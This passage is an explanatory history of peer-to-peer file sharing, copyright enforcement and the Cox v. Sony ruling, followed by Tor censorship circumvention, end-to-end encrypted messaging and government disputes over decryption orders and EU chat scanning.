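| BitTorrent, 2001 | Websites listed files and trackers introduced users | Operators of websites and trackers | Pirate Bay convictions, 2009 |
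| BitTorrent without trackers, 2005 | Websites listed short codes and users' machines did the rest | Websites and internet providers | Orders to block websites |

### From one index to none

Web-based music services such as My.MP3 were easy to sue because they kept the songs on their own computers. Napster left the songs on its users' hard drives. Each user's program sent a list of the user's songs to Napster's servers, and anyone who wanted a song could search these lists. The server replied with the address of a machine that had the song, and the two users' machines transferred the file directly.

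Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and Napster compared itself to Sony. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. But Sony had no control over a Betamax after selling it, while Napster still kept its index in one place and could block users who supplied infringing songs. The labels notified Napster of thousands of infringing files and then showed that the files were still available. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, and the company later went bankrupt.

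Two programmers at an AOL subsidiary released Gnutella in March 2000, while the Napster case was under way. AOL shut down the project, but open-source developers continued it. Gnutella had no central index to block, because each machine passed a search to its neighbours, which passed it to theirs. If every machine has four connections and a search travels seven steps, it can reach 4 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁶) = 4,372 machines, and reaching them takes at least that many messages.

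This was an inefficient way to find a song. In July 2000 a rush of Napster users helped to crash the network, which remained unusable for more than a month. The network also had no remedy for the freeloading that Biddle and colleagues described. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, and the top 1% of machines returned nearly half of all responses. In Wu's history, the basic trade-off of the period was that removing intermediaries gave plaintiffs fewer targets but made networks slower and less reliable.

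As a compromise, Kazaa's developers, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, built a network in which machines with fast connections indexed files for slower ones. Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast, paid to offer programs for the same network. By late 2001 the network had two to four million people online at once. Kazaa's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, and Grokster kept servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

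The design protected the companies in court for a while. In April 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, noting that users could keep sharing files with little interruption if both companies closed. Wu doubted that the decision would survive. An appeals court upheld it, but in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it on the different ground of inducement. Justice Sotomayor recounts in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) that the companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter files and earned more when people used the software more. This evidence came from the companies' conduct, so changing the network could not have hidden it.

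In May 2010, a federal judge found the maker of LimeWire, a popular program for Gnutella, liable on the same grounds, and in October ordered it to disable searching and sharing. The company could switch off recent versions remotely, but older copies kept working, and an unauthorised "Pirate Edition" appeared within weeks. The company later paid the labels $105 million. Gnutella survived, but most of its ordinary users had reached it through LimeWire.

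Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 to distribute large files efficiently. It was in some ways more centralised than Gnutella, so it doesn't fit an account in which each design escapes the previous lawsuit. A BitTorrent program splits a file into pieces, and people who are still downloading it send each other the pieces they have. The program favours those who upload in return, which reduces the freeloading that hurt Gnutella. To start, the user needs a small "torrent" file, which contains digital fingerprints of the pieces and the address of a tracker, a server that helps downloaders find one another. Cohen left the search for torrent files to websites.

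The best known of those websites was the Pirate Bay in Sweden. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men connected with it to a year in prison each and ordered them to pay 30 million kronor. An appeals court later shortened the prison terms it reviewed and raised the damages.

By then BitTorrent could work without a tracker. From 2005, developers added a distributed hash table, which spreads the tracker's job across users' machines. Every machine and every torrent gets a long number, and each machine stores contact details for users sharing torrents whose numbers are close to its own. The distance between two numbers is the binary number formed by writing a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they match. For a torrent numbered 1011, a machine numbered 1001 is at distance 0010, or 2, while a machine numbered 0011 is at distance 1000, or 8, so the first machine keeps the record.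 Each step of a search moves to a closer machine and roughly halves the remaining distance, so a search among a million machines takes about 20 steps.

Magnet links then removed the need to download a torrent file from a website. A magnet link contains little more than the torrent's number. The user's program looks that number up in the table, finds people who have the file and gets the rest of the information from them. The Pirate Bay closed its tracker in late 2009 and switched to magnet links in 2012. A user soon packed the site's entire catalogue of links into a file of about 90 megabytes, small enough for anyone to keep as a backup.

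Other developers borrowed from this history. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, contrasted Napster's fate with Gnutella's survival, and AI companies later released models by torrent.

### Wu's theory of avoidance

People who dislike a law can try to change it through lobbying or litigation, or they can leave it unchanged and avoid it. Wu's central claim is that writing code is a form of avoidance. He compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for gaps between a law's goals and its practical limits, then reshapes behaviour to fit those gaps.

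The two methods suit different groups. A repeal benefits everyone who dislikes the law, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so somebody has to organise them. Avoidance benefits whoever pays for it. Wu illustrates this with a driver who would gain $50 from speeding but faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys. A $40 radar detector that removes all risk makes speeding worth $10. A $100,000 campaign to repeal the speed limit would be a better bargain for 100,000 such drivers, at a dollar each, but nobody can collect the dollars. In general, people will buy a way round the law when

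expected benefit > (expected punishment − reduction from the tool) + cost of the tool.

Music listeners were a large, disorganised group with almost no influence on copyright legislation. A free program benefited each of them immediately, without requiring them to cooperate politically.

But code works only against laws with particular weaknesses, and copyright had two. For centuries, it had relied on gatekeepers such as publishers and record manufacturers, because ordinary people could not make and distribute copies on a large scale. Wu found hardly any enforcement against home copying before the 1990s. File sharing made every listener a distributor, so copyright owners had to pursue them one at a time, which was expensive.

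Copyright also lacked public support when it restricted copying that didn't involve sales. In a 1989 survey for Congress, 63% of people thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend, while 76% objected to selling copies. File-sharing programs presented the exchange as closer to taping for a friend, although users were sharing with millions of strangers. In a 2000 survey, 78% of people who downloaded music did not think they were stealing.

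The labels tried the remaining option in September 2003, when they began suing individual users. Such suits had been so rare that the first ones "sent shock waves through the legal community", according to *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation* (Lemley and Reese, 2004). The labels had taken action against about 35,000 people by December 2008, when they announced an end to the campaign. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. A jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student who did not settle, to pay $675,000 over 30 songs.

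By Wu's formula, even this many suits might not deter a rational user. If 20 million people shared music during those five years and a typical settlement cost $4,000, the chance of being sued was 35,000 in 20 million, or 0.175%, and the expected cost was $7. People don't calculate this way, and a frightening news story can deter them more than the odds justify. A 2006 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the publicised threats reduced the supply of pirated music, but a substantial amount remained.

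### Did the method generalise?

Wu predicted in 2003 that few other laws would be as vulnerable as copyright. One of his examples, offshore gambling, supports this prediction. Casinos had avoided territorial limits by moving their servers abroad, but they still depended on gatekeepers, the banks and card networks that handled American customers' payments. In 2006 Congress prohibited gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and required these gatekeepers to help block them. PartyGaming, then a leading operator, left the American market.

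A better test is to compare how different laws are enforced against users of the same software. People have also used peer-to-peer networks to share images of child sexual abuse. Police trace these users through their internet addresses, and the public strongly supports prosecuting them. Prosecution has not eliminated the crime, but investigators can pursue individuals without the backlash that the record labels faced. Public support therefore seems to matter as much as network design. The encryption export controls, which relied on identifiable manufacturers and had little support among the people they affected, were vulnerable in much the way Wu describes.

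Wu was less accurate about who would take part. He thought file sharing might remain limited to a technically skilled minority while everybody else kept paying for music, but internet access soon became ordinary. Global recorded-music revenue fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014), which attributes at least some of the fall to file sharing.

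Avoidance also led to more political activity than his theory suggests. Sweden's Pirate Party won 7% of the vote in the European election of June 2009, less than two months after the Pirate Bay verdict. In January 2012 a huge online protest stopped two American bills that would have targeted foreign piracy sites. The opposition included Google and Wikipedia, and much of it concerned the danger to lawful websites, so the bills' defeat was not a case of widespread file sharing foreclosing new law.

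### DeCSS and the limits of a court order

Film studios had tried to avoid the music industry's problem by encrypting DVDs. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He said he wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player.

The studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which bans tools for breaking copy protection. Wu sees the ban as an attempt to rebuild the gatekeeper system, since it would make copying a specialist's job again. A federal judge barred the magazine from posting DeCSS or linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that code is speech, as Bernstein had argued about encryption, but held that Congress could regulate what this code did.

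The order had almost no effect on the program's availability. People printed it on T-shirts, turned it into a haiku and encoded it as a prime number. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. But the ban still worked against businesses. In 2004 American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software, and in 2009 a judge blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. No large American company could sell a program to copy DVDs, although anyone could still find one.

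### What enforcement achieved

France's 2009 HADOPI law targeted users. An account holder received two warnings, after which a third offence could lead to a court case and a suspension of internet access for up to a month.

To estimate the law's effect, Danaher and colleagues obtained weekly iTunes sales from the four largest record companies for July 2008 to May 2011. They compared the change in France with the average change in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. This difference-in-differences design uses the other countries to estimate what would have happened in France without the law. French sales were about 22.5% higher than the comparison predicted (0.203 on a natural logarithmic scale). The four companies sold an average of 491,000 songs a week in France, against an estimated 401,000 without the law.

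The rise was 30% for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for a group including classical and jazz. One would expect this pattern if pirates had started buying music, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the rise differed by genre.

Sales began to rise in spring 2009, while parliament was still debating the bill and more than a year before the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. Publicity may have frightened or persuaded people, but with only one treated country, the researchers could not separate that effect from anything else particular to France that spring. The labels supplied the data, and their international trade body paid one researcher to present the results. The researchers estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year, only slightly more than the roughly €12 million it cost to run the agency, though they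 could not count any gains outside iTunes music.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behaviour of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014), however, surveyed 2,000 people online and found no substantial deterrent effect. Better-informed users moved from the monitored peer-to-peer networks to channels the agency did not monitor. The two results are compatible if the publicity led some casual pirates to buy from iTunes while committed ones changed their methods. France abolished the suspension penalty in 2013.

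Closing a large service gives researchers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In January 2012 American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, which lacked BitTorrent's protection because it stored files on its own servers. Danaher and Smith found in *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014) that the closure raised three major studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found that the average effect at cinemas was negative and that only widely released films gained. They suggested that piracy had given smaller films free publicity.

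These gains may not last. When German authorities closed the streaming site Kino.to in 2011, users soon found replacements. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that a later Italian study covering more than two dozen sites also found a relapse.

British courts took a different route and ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. The orders came in three rounds that make a useful comparison:

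- **2012, the Pirate Bay alone.** Use of legal services did not rise. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that people went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks, which hide what a user is visiting from the internet provider.
- **2013, 19 sites.** Former users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average, according to Smith's summary of an earlier version of the study. The rise was 3.5% for the lightest users of those sites and 23.6% for the heaviest.
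- **2014, 53 sites.** Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016), in *Website Blocking Revisited*, used monthly records of more than 50,000 people. Piracy fell by 22% among those whom the blocks affected and by 16% among all users, as Smith's summary of that report puts it.

The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. Getting around one block takes a user a few minutes, but getting around 53 might take an evening. The blocked sites' files and the software all survived, so this is good evidence that enforcement can reduce use without destroying copies. The funding is a reason for caution, since Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclosed that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the film studios' trade association, though they said the association had no control over the work.

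### Enforcement or streaming?

Music piracy in the United States was declining before Spotify, which is often credited with the decline, opened there in July 2011. The market-research firm NPD estimated that 16% of US internet users downloaded music through peer-to-peer programs in late 2007 and 9% in late 2010, just after LimeWire's shutdown. Apple's iTunes store and free music on YouTube could explain some of that drop, but so could the lawsuits.

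Licensing seems to have mattered more than enforcement over the longer period. By 2024 recorded-music revenue had recovered to $29.6 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and more than two-thirds of it came from streaming. No study of enforcement has found a gain as large or as long-lasting.

An experiment with BitTorrent users found that free films and television did little to reduce BitTorrent use when the catalogue didn't match a household's tastes. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2018) worked with a telecommunications company that gave randomly chosen households 45 days of free viewing. On average, these households were no less likely to use BitTorrent, but among those whose tastes matched the catalogue, the probability of using it fell by 18%.

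MUSO, which tracks piracy and sells anti-piracy services, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy sites in 2024, down from 229 billion in 2023. Television accounted for about 97 billion of the 2024 visits and music for 14 billion. A music subscription usually includes nearly everything a listener wants, whereas television viewers may need several subscriptions to follow a few programmes. Visits are a crude measure, since one person can make hundreds, but they show that piracy has not disappeared.

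Licensed streaming probably did more than enforcement to reduce music piracy, but enforcement had a larger effect than its critics acknowledge. The two also depended on each other. If copyright law could not have been enforced against companies, a rival to Spotify could have offered the same catalogue just as conveniently and paid musicians nothing, as Napster had come close to doing.

### Cox v. Sony

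American labels turned to internet providers because they had no central index operator to sue and too many users to pursue. Cox Communications had about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the labels sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyright. Cox issued warnings and temporary suspensions but permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court upheld part of the verdict but set aside the damages for recalculation.

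On 25 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. It holds that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

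The Court ruled more broadly than it needed to in order to decide the case for Cox. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a party that knew of infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026), the ruling would probably affect a similar suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

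Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. The DMCA protects providers from certain copyright claims if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that this protection is now obsolete because providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability. A provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom a competitor had just cut off for years of piracy.

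Peer-to-peer design helped bring this case about but did not decide it. The labels wanted providers to police infringement because, as the Supreme Court observed, it is so widespread that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide". The majority relied on the Betamax ruling of 1984 and a film-copyright case from 1911, and its reasoning would apply equally if Cox's customers had emailed each other songs. Congress could still pass a law requiring providers to act, and the decision does not affect British blocking orders.

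File sharing never legally foreclosed copyright. Legislators strengthened the law as file sharing spread, and courts shut down one company after another. In practice, file sharing came close to foreclosing copyright in music during the first decade, because tens of millions of people ignored a law that nobody could enforce against most of them. It was later contained, with licensed companies serving most listeners and BitTorrent still available. The outcome for television and film is less settled. In the United States, the Cox ruling has removed much of the pressure that copyright owners could put on internet providers, the last gatekeeper they had left.

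## Tor and encrypted messaging, 2002 to 2026

Censors outside the United States still depend on internet providers to block sites. Tor, a free program that works through a network of volunteers' computers, gets people past those blocks and hides which sites they visit. No company runs the network. End-to-end encrypted messaging, by contrast, spread because a few companies, chiefly Meta and Apple, turned it on for billions of people who had not asked for it. Both spread after the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000, so neither needed the kind of legal workarounds that PGP did.

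### How Tor hides a connection

Encrypting a web page hides its contents but not its address, so an internet provider can see that a customer visited a debt adviser's site even if it can't read the page. Tor breaks the link between visitor and site by sending traffic through three relays:

- The user's program downloads a public list of relays, picks three and agrees on a separate key with each. It then wraps the request in three layers of encryption.
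- The entry relay removes the outer layer. It knows the user's address but not the destination.
- The middle relay removes the second layer and learns only which relays are on either side of it.
- The exit relay removes the last layer and contacts the website. It knows the destination but not the user.

Despite onion routing's layers of encryption, an attacker who can watch both the entry and the exit can match the timing of the traffic. If the attacker runs 10% of the capacity at each end, a random route exposes the user with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A user who chose 100 fresh routes would be exposed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tor therefore keeps the same entry relay for months. Ninety percent of users will then have an honest entry relay, and the attacker cannot match their traffic during that time, however many routes those users build. In 2024 German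 public broadcasters reported that investigators had used timing analysis to identify an administrator of a child abuse site.

Tor is partly centralised. About nine servers, run by operators the project knows and trusts, vote every hour on the list of relays. Seizing most of them would disrupt the network, but they are in several countries.

### A Navy project that needed strangers

Paul Syverson and two colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory invented onion routing in the mid-1990s to protect government communications. Syverson then designed Tor with two programmers, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, and they opened the network to the public in October 2002. The Navy had a practical reason to let outsiders in, because if only naval personnel used the network, the operator of any website they visited through it would know they were from the Navy.

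Tor's release was an irreversible deployment because anyone could copy the code and run relays. Nothing in its origins suggests that the designers were trying to release it before a law could restrict it, so it wasn't a preemptive release.

The Tor Project, a non-profit organisation, has managed Tor's development since 2006, and the US government has paid for much of it through the State Department, the National Science Foundation and bodies that support broadcasting into censored countries. The government provided more than half of the project's income in the 2021–22 financial year and about 35% two years later. Tor therefore has supporters within the government, among officials whose programmes abroad depend on it, but other officials have worked to defeat it. In "Tor Stinks", a presentation that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the National Security Agency conceded that it would never be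 able to identify all Tor users all the time.

Congress has never come close to banning Tor. US government funding for Tor may be part of the reason, though American law would make such a ban difficult anyway. The funding also makes Tor dependent on the government, which the volunteer network was supposed to avoid. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the grant that supports the Open Technology Fund, one of Tor's funders, then reversed the decision after the fund sued.

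### Blocking Tor in China and Russia

A copy of PGP works on a laptop with no internet connection, but Tor works only if it can reach a relay through an internet provider, and a government can order that provider to block it. The list of relays is public, so a censor can download it and block every address, as China did in September 2009.

To get around blocking, Tor offers bridges, which are relays left off its public list. The project gives out their addresses a few at a time to make it hard for a censor to collect them all. Philipp Winter and Stefan Lindskog tested this defence from a rented machine in China for their paper *How the Great Firewall of China Is Blocking Tor* (2012). They could reach fewer than 2% of the public relays. When they connected to private bridges of their own, whose addresses nobody else had, the firewall recognised the distinctive way a Tor connection opened.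 Within minutes, another computer in China contacted the bridge and tried to start a Tor connection. If the bridge responded, the firewall blocked it.

Roya Ensafi and colleagues (2015) found that these probes had become much faster, usually arriving within about a second, and came from more than 16,000 addresses. By then, Tor's developers had designed bridges that don't reply unless the visitor knows a secret, which users receive along with the address. Arun Dunna, Ciarán O'Brien and Phillipa Gill (2018) tested unpublished bridges from China and found that the firewall still blocked the plain ones, but those that required a secret worked.

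Chinese censors have not always been quick to block Tor. Some bridges come built into the Tor program, so anyone can look up their addresses, yet David Fifield and Lynn Tsai (2016) found that the firewall took between 2 and 36 days to block new ones. Even so, for much of the 2010s Tor estimated that it had only thousands of daily users in China, where hundreds of millions of people were online. The censors have contained Tor, although a determined person can still get through.

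Russia was a harder test because Tor was already popular there. Before the block, the Tor Project estimated that Russia had more than 300,000 daily users, about 15% of the world total and second only to the United States. Because an anonymity network can't count individuals, the project counts requests for Tor's list of relays and assumes that each user makes about ten a day.

Some Russian providers began blocking Tor on 1 December 2021, and the regulator blocked the Tor Project's website a week later. Direct connections fell over the following weeks but did not stop, partly because not every provider blocked them. Use of bridges grew several-fold. The Tor Project won an appeal in 2022 because the original court had ruled without hearing from it, but a court banned the site again within months.

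Since then the Russian state has targeted circumvention tools more broadly, particularly virtual private networks (VPNs). Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes increased blocking of VPNs and more removals from app stores. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that the government's budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, and that a ministry plans to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. Filtering is a recurring expense for the state, at about 20 billion roubles a year. Developers can publish a new disguise for Tor traffic at any time, and the censor then has to find a way to detect it.

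### Domain fronting and the cloud companies

For a few years, Tor's developers could disguise connections to Tor in a way that censors had strong reason not to block. A request to a secure website normally names the site twice, once in the open, where the internet provider can read it, and once inside the encryption. In domain fronting, the visible name is that of an ordinary site on a large cloud service, while the encrypted name is that of a Tor bridge on the same service. The cloud company's servers read the encrypted name and pass the request to the bridge. To stop this, a censor would have to block the whole cloud service, along with thousands of businesses that use it.

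Tor used domain fronting to send traffic through Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Signal, a non-profit encrypted messenger, used it to reach people in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In April 2018 Google changed its network so that fronting stopped working, and said it had never officially supported the practice. Amazon announced a similar change within weeks and threatened to suspend Signal's account. Microsoft allowed fronting for several more years.

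No court had ordered Google or Amazon to stop domain fronting. The same month, Russia blocked millions of the two companies' addresses while trying to stop the messaging service Telegram, which shows that a cloud company risks having its own addresses blocked when it shelters someone else's traffic. Google said it had planned its change long before. Whatever the motive, domain fronting had made a network without gatekeepers depend on three companies, and two of them withdrew their cooperation.

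Russia's attempt to block Telegram failed. The block disrupted shops, banks and other unrelated services, Telegram kept rerouting its traffic, and Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. For two years Russia could not enforce the ban in practice, but this limit on its power didn't last. During that time, Russia required internet providers to install filtering equipment that the regulator controls directly, and in August 2025 it restricted calls on both Telegram and WhatsApp.

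### Closing the markets without closing Tor

Tor can also hide the location of a website. Ross Ulbricht relied on this when he opened the drug market Silk Road in 2011. Federal agents arrested him in San Francisco in October 2013, partly because a tax investigator had searched for the first public mention of the market and found a forum post by someone who had later given an e-mail address containing Ulbricht's full name. The FBI said it found Silk Road's server through a misconfigured login page, but several security researchers doubted this.

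The founder of AlphaBay, a much larger market, made a similar mistake by putting a personal e-mail address in its welcome messages to new users. Before American authorities closed AlphaBay in July 2017, Dutch police had secretly taken control of Hansa, a rival market. Customers fleeing AlphaBay signed up on Hansa, and for about a month police recorded their orders and delivery addresses.

None of these operations required police to shut down Tor, and none stopped the trade for long. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin (2015) followed sales on 16 markets for more than two years and found that business recovered after Silk Road closed. Police could reach an individual market because people had to run it, deliver packages and handle money. But they had to start again with each new market, so this kind of enforcement works better against serious offenders than against large numbers of minor ones.

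### Encryption that users don't have to think about

Anyone could send an encrypted message with PGP in 1991, but they first had to make keys, exchange them with friends and check that the keys were genuine. WhatsApp does all this automatically. In end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them.

WhatsApp uses a protocol from Signal's developers that constantly changes keys. In outline, a phone puts the current key *k*₀ through a one-way function *H* to get the next key, *k*₁ = *H*(*k*₀), and then deletes the old one. A thief who steals *k*₅₀ can calculate *k*₅₁ but can't work backward to *k*₄₉, so earlier messages stay secret. The two phones also regularly mix in new random data, after which the thief can't read later messages either.

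Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end since 2011. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made surveillance a commercial problem for American technology companies. In September 2014 Apple released an iPhone operating system that prevented it from unlocking phones for police, and two months later WhatsApp began encrypting messages between Android phones. WhatsApp completed the rollout in April 2016, when it had about a billion users. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Facebook Messenger in December 2023. As with Tor, American public money had helped, through the nearly $3 million that the Open Technology Fund gave Signal's developers.

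Meta and Apple wanted to keep customers' trust, and some of their engineers had strong views about surveillance. There is little evidence that the companies timed their rollout of end-to-end encryption to come before a particular bill, so it does not count as a preemptive release. The rollout is also only partly irreversible. Anyone can keep a copy of Signal's published code, but Meta and Apple still control the apps, the updates and the directories that phones use to look up each other's keys.

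Control over a messaging service matters because the company that runs it could change what it delivers. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a provider could silently add a government investigator to a conversation. The encryption would still work, but the investigator would receive the messages too. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected that users could then never trust the list of people in a chat.

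Backups gave investigators even easier access to messages. For years Apple held the keys to most iCloud backups, which often included messages, and could hand over the contents in response to a warrant. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps those keys on users' devices.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections.

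The order shows that a cipher's strength can matter very little. The phone needed about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode. Without the other limits, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or a million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The FBI couldn't write the software itself, because an iPhone runs only operating systems that Apple has digitally signed. Apple therefore controlled whether such software could run, even though it did not know the passcode.

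Apple refused, arguing that an eighteenth-century statute about court orders did not let a judge force engineers to weaken their own product. A magistrate in New York accepted a similar argument in a separate drugs case. Before the California court held its hearing, the FBI found a contractor who could open the phone and dropped the case in March 2016. No higher court decided whether the statute gave judges that power.

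Apple's customers don't deserve the credit for stopping the order. In a Pew survey that February, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill to make companies provide readable data under court order, but Congress never voted on it. Industry opposition helped stop the bill, and so did the FBI having just shown that it could get into the phone another way.

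Breaking into devices has since become a common substitute for such orders. In 2020, French police infected the phones of EncroChat, a service popular with organised criminals, and read their messages for weeks. By 2023, European police had credited the operation with more than 6,500 arrests. In December 2024, US federal cybersecurity officials even advised people to use encrypted messaging, after Chinese hackers had penetrated the country's telephone networks and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

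### Orders to companies in Australia and Britain

Australia passed the kind of law that Congress had avoided. Its Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 lets officials ask a company for voluntary help, require it to use an ability it already has, or require it to build a new one. But the act forbids orders to create a "systemic weakness", including orders to build a new way of decrypting everybody's messages. Critics thought the phrase was too vague to rely on. In the first few years, police forces reported dozens of voluntary requests and no orders to build anything. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how much the compulsory powers encouraged companies to agree to the voluntary requests.

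British ministers used a similar power against Apple. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they can issue secret technical capability notices. Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026) explains that these notices require companies to change their services so that investigators can use their powers. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one, and Apple then stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) describes the feature as withdrawn from British users entirely, while Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) refers only to new users. The descriptions differ because Apple blocked new users at once but announced that existing users would have to turn the feature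 off later.

British users kept end-to-end encryption for iMessage and FaceTime but lost the option of extending it to backups, photographs, notes and several other kinds of stored data. Apple removed the feature from the whole country by changing what it offered there, even though millions of phones could still run the software. Users elsewhere could still turn it on in late November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

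The dispute then became diplomatic. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges who heard Apple's challenge, set out the sequence. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September and that the US government was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

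Ministers had refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and stated that the government had given Apple one. Martin reports that the judges found confirming the notice would give adversaries no information they could not get elsewhere. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Carmichael and colleagues expect a hearing on the main claims in the first half of 2027, when the tribunal will also consider a challenge by Privacy International, Liberty and two other claimants. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes that challenge.

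The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and that online data should be no different. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help investigators. On this view, Apple's new feature removed a power the state already had. Apple's supporters reply that providing a key to one customer's backup requires a system that holds keys to all of them, which hackers or other governments may also get into.

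### The European Union's scanning proposal

The European Commission proposed in May 2022 to let authorities order online services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Because the services can't read those messages, the likely method was client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. Apple had designed such a system for photos being uploaded to iCloud in 2021 and abandoned it the next year after an outcry.

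What a scanner looks for matters as much as where it runs. Matching pictures against a list of known material rarely produces errors, but recognising new material, or an adult grooming a child, requires software to classify content that is not on any list. If a service checked a billion innocent items a day, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of them at an error rate of one in a million, and a million at a rate of one in a thousand. Someone would have to review the flagged items.

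The European Parliament took a position in 2023 that protected end-to-end encryption. After five presidencies of the EU Council had failed to find a workable model, Denmark secured a compromise among national governments in November 2025 that dropped both mandatory scanning and the scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages (Euronews, 2025). Negotiations with Parliament began in December 2025.

Meanwhile, a temporary law that allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily was expiring. Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026, and the law lapsed on 3 April (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council tried again, and on 9 July members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject its text (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading*, 2026), but rejection at that stage requires a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so the text survived. Parliament then amended it to exclude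 end-to-end encrypted communications.

The Council accepted the amended law on 23 July, and it runs until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt services. But CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that governments reserved their position on the permanent law.

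Accounts differ on whether the permanent law covers encrypted content. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally taken it out of scope. The Council of the EU said in June that encrypted communications are within scope, but that providers have no obligation to decrypt them or create access to them. The difference could matter for voluntary scanning by companies. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encryption in the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

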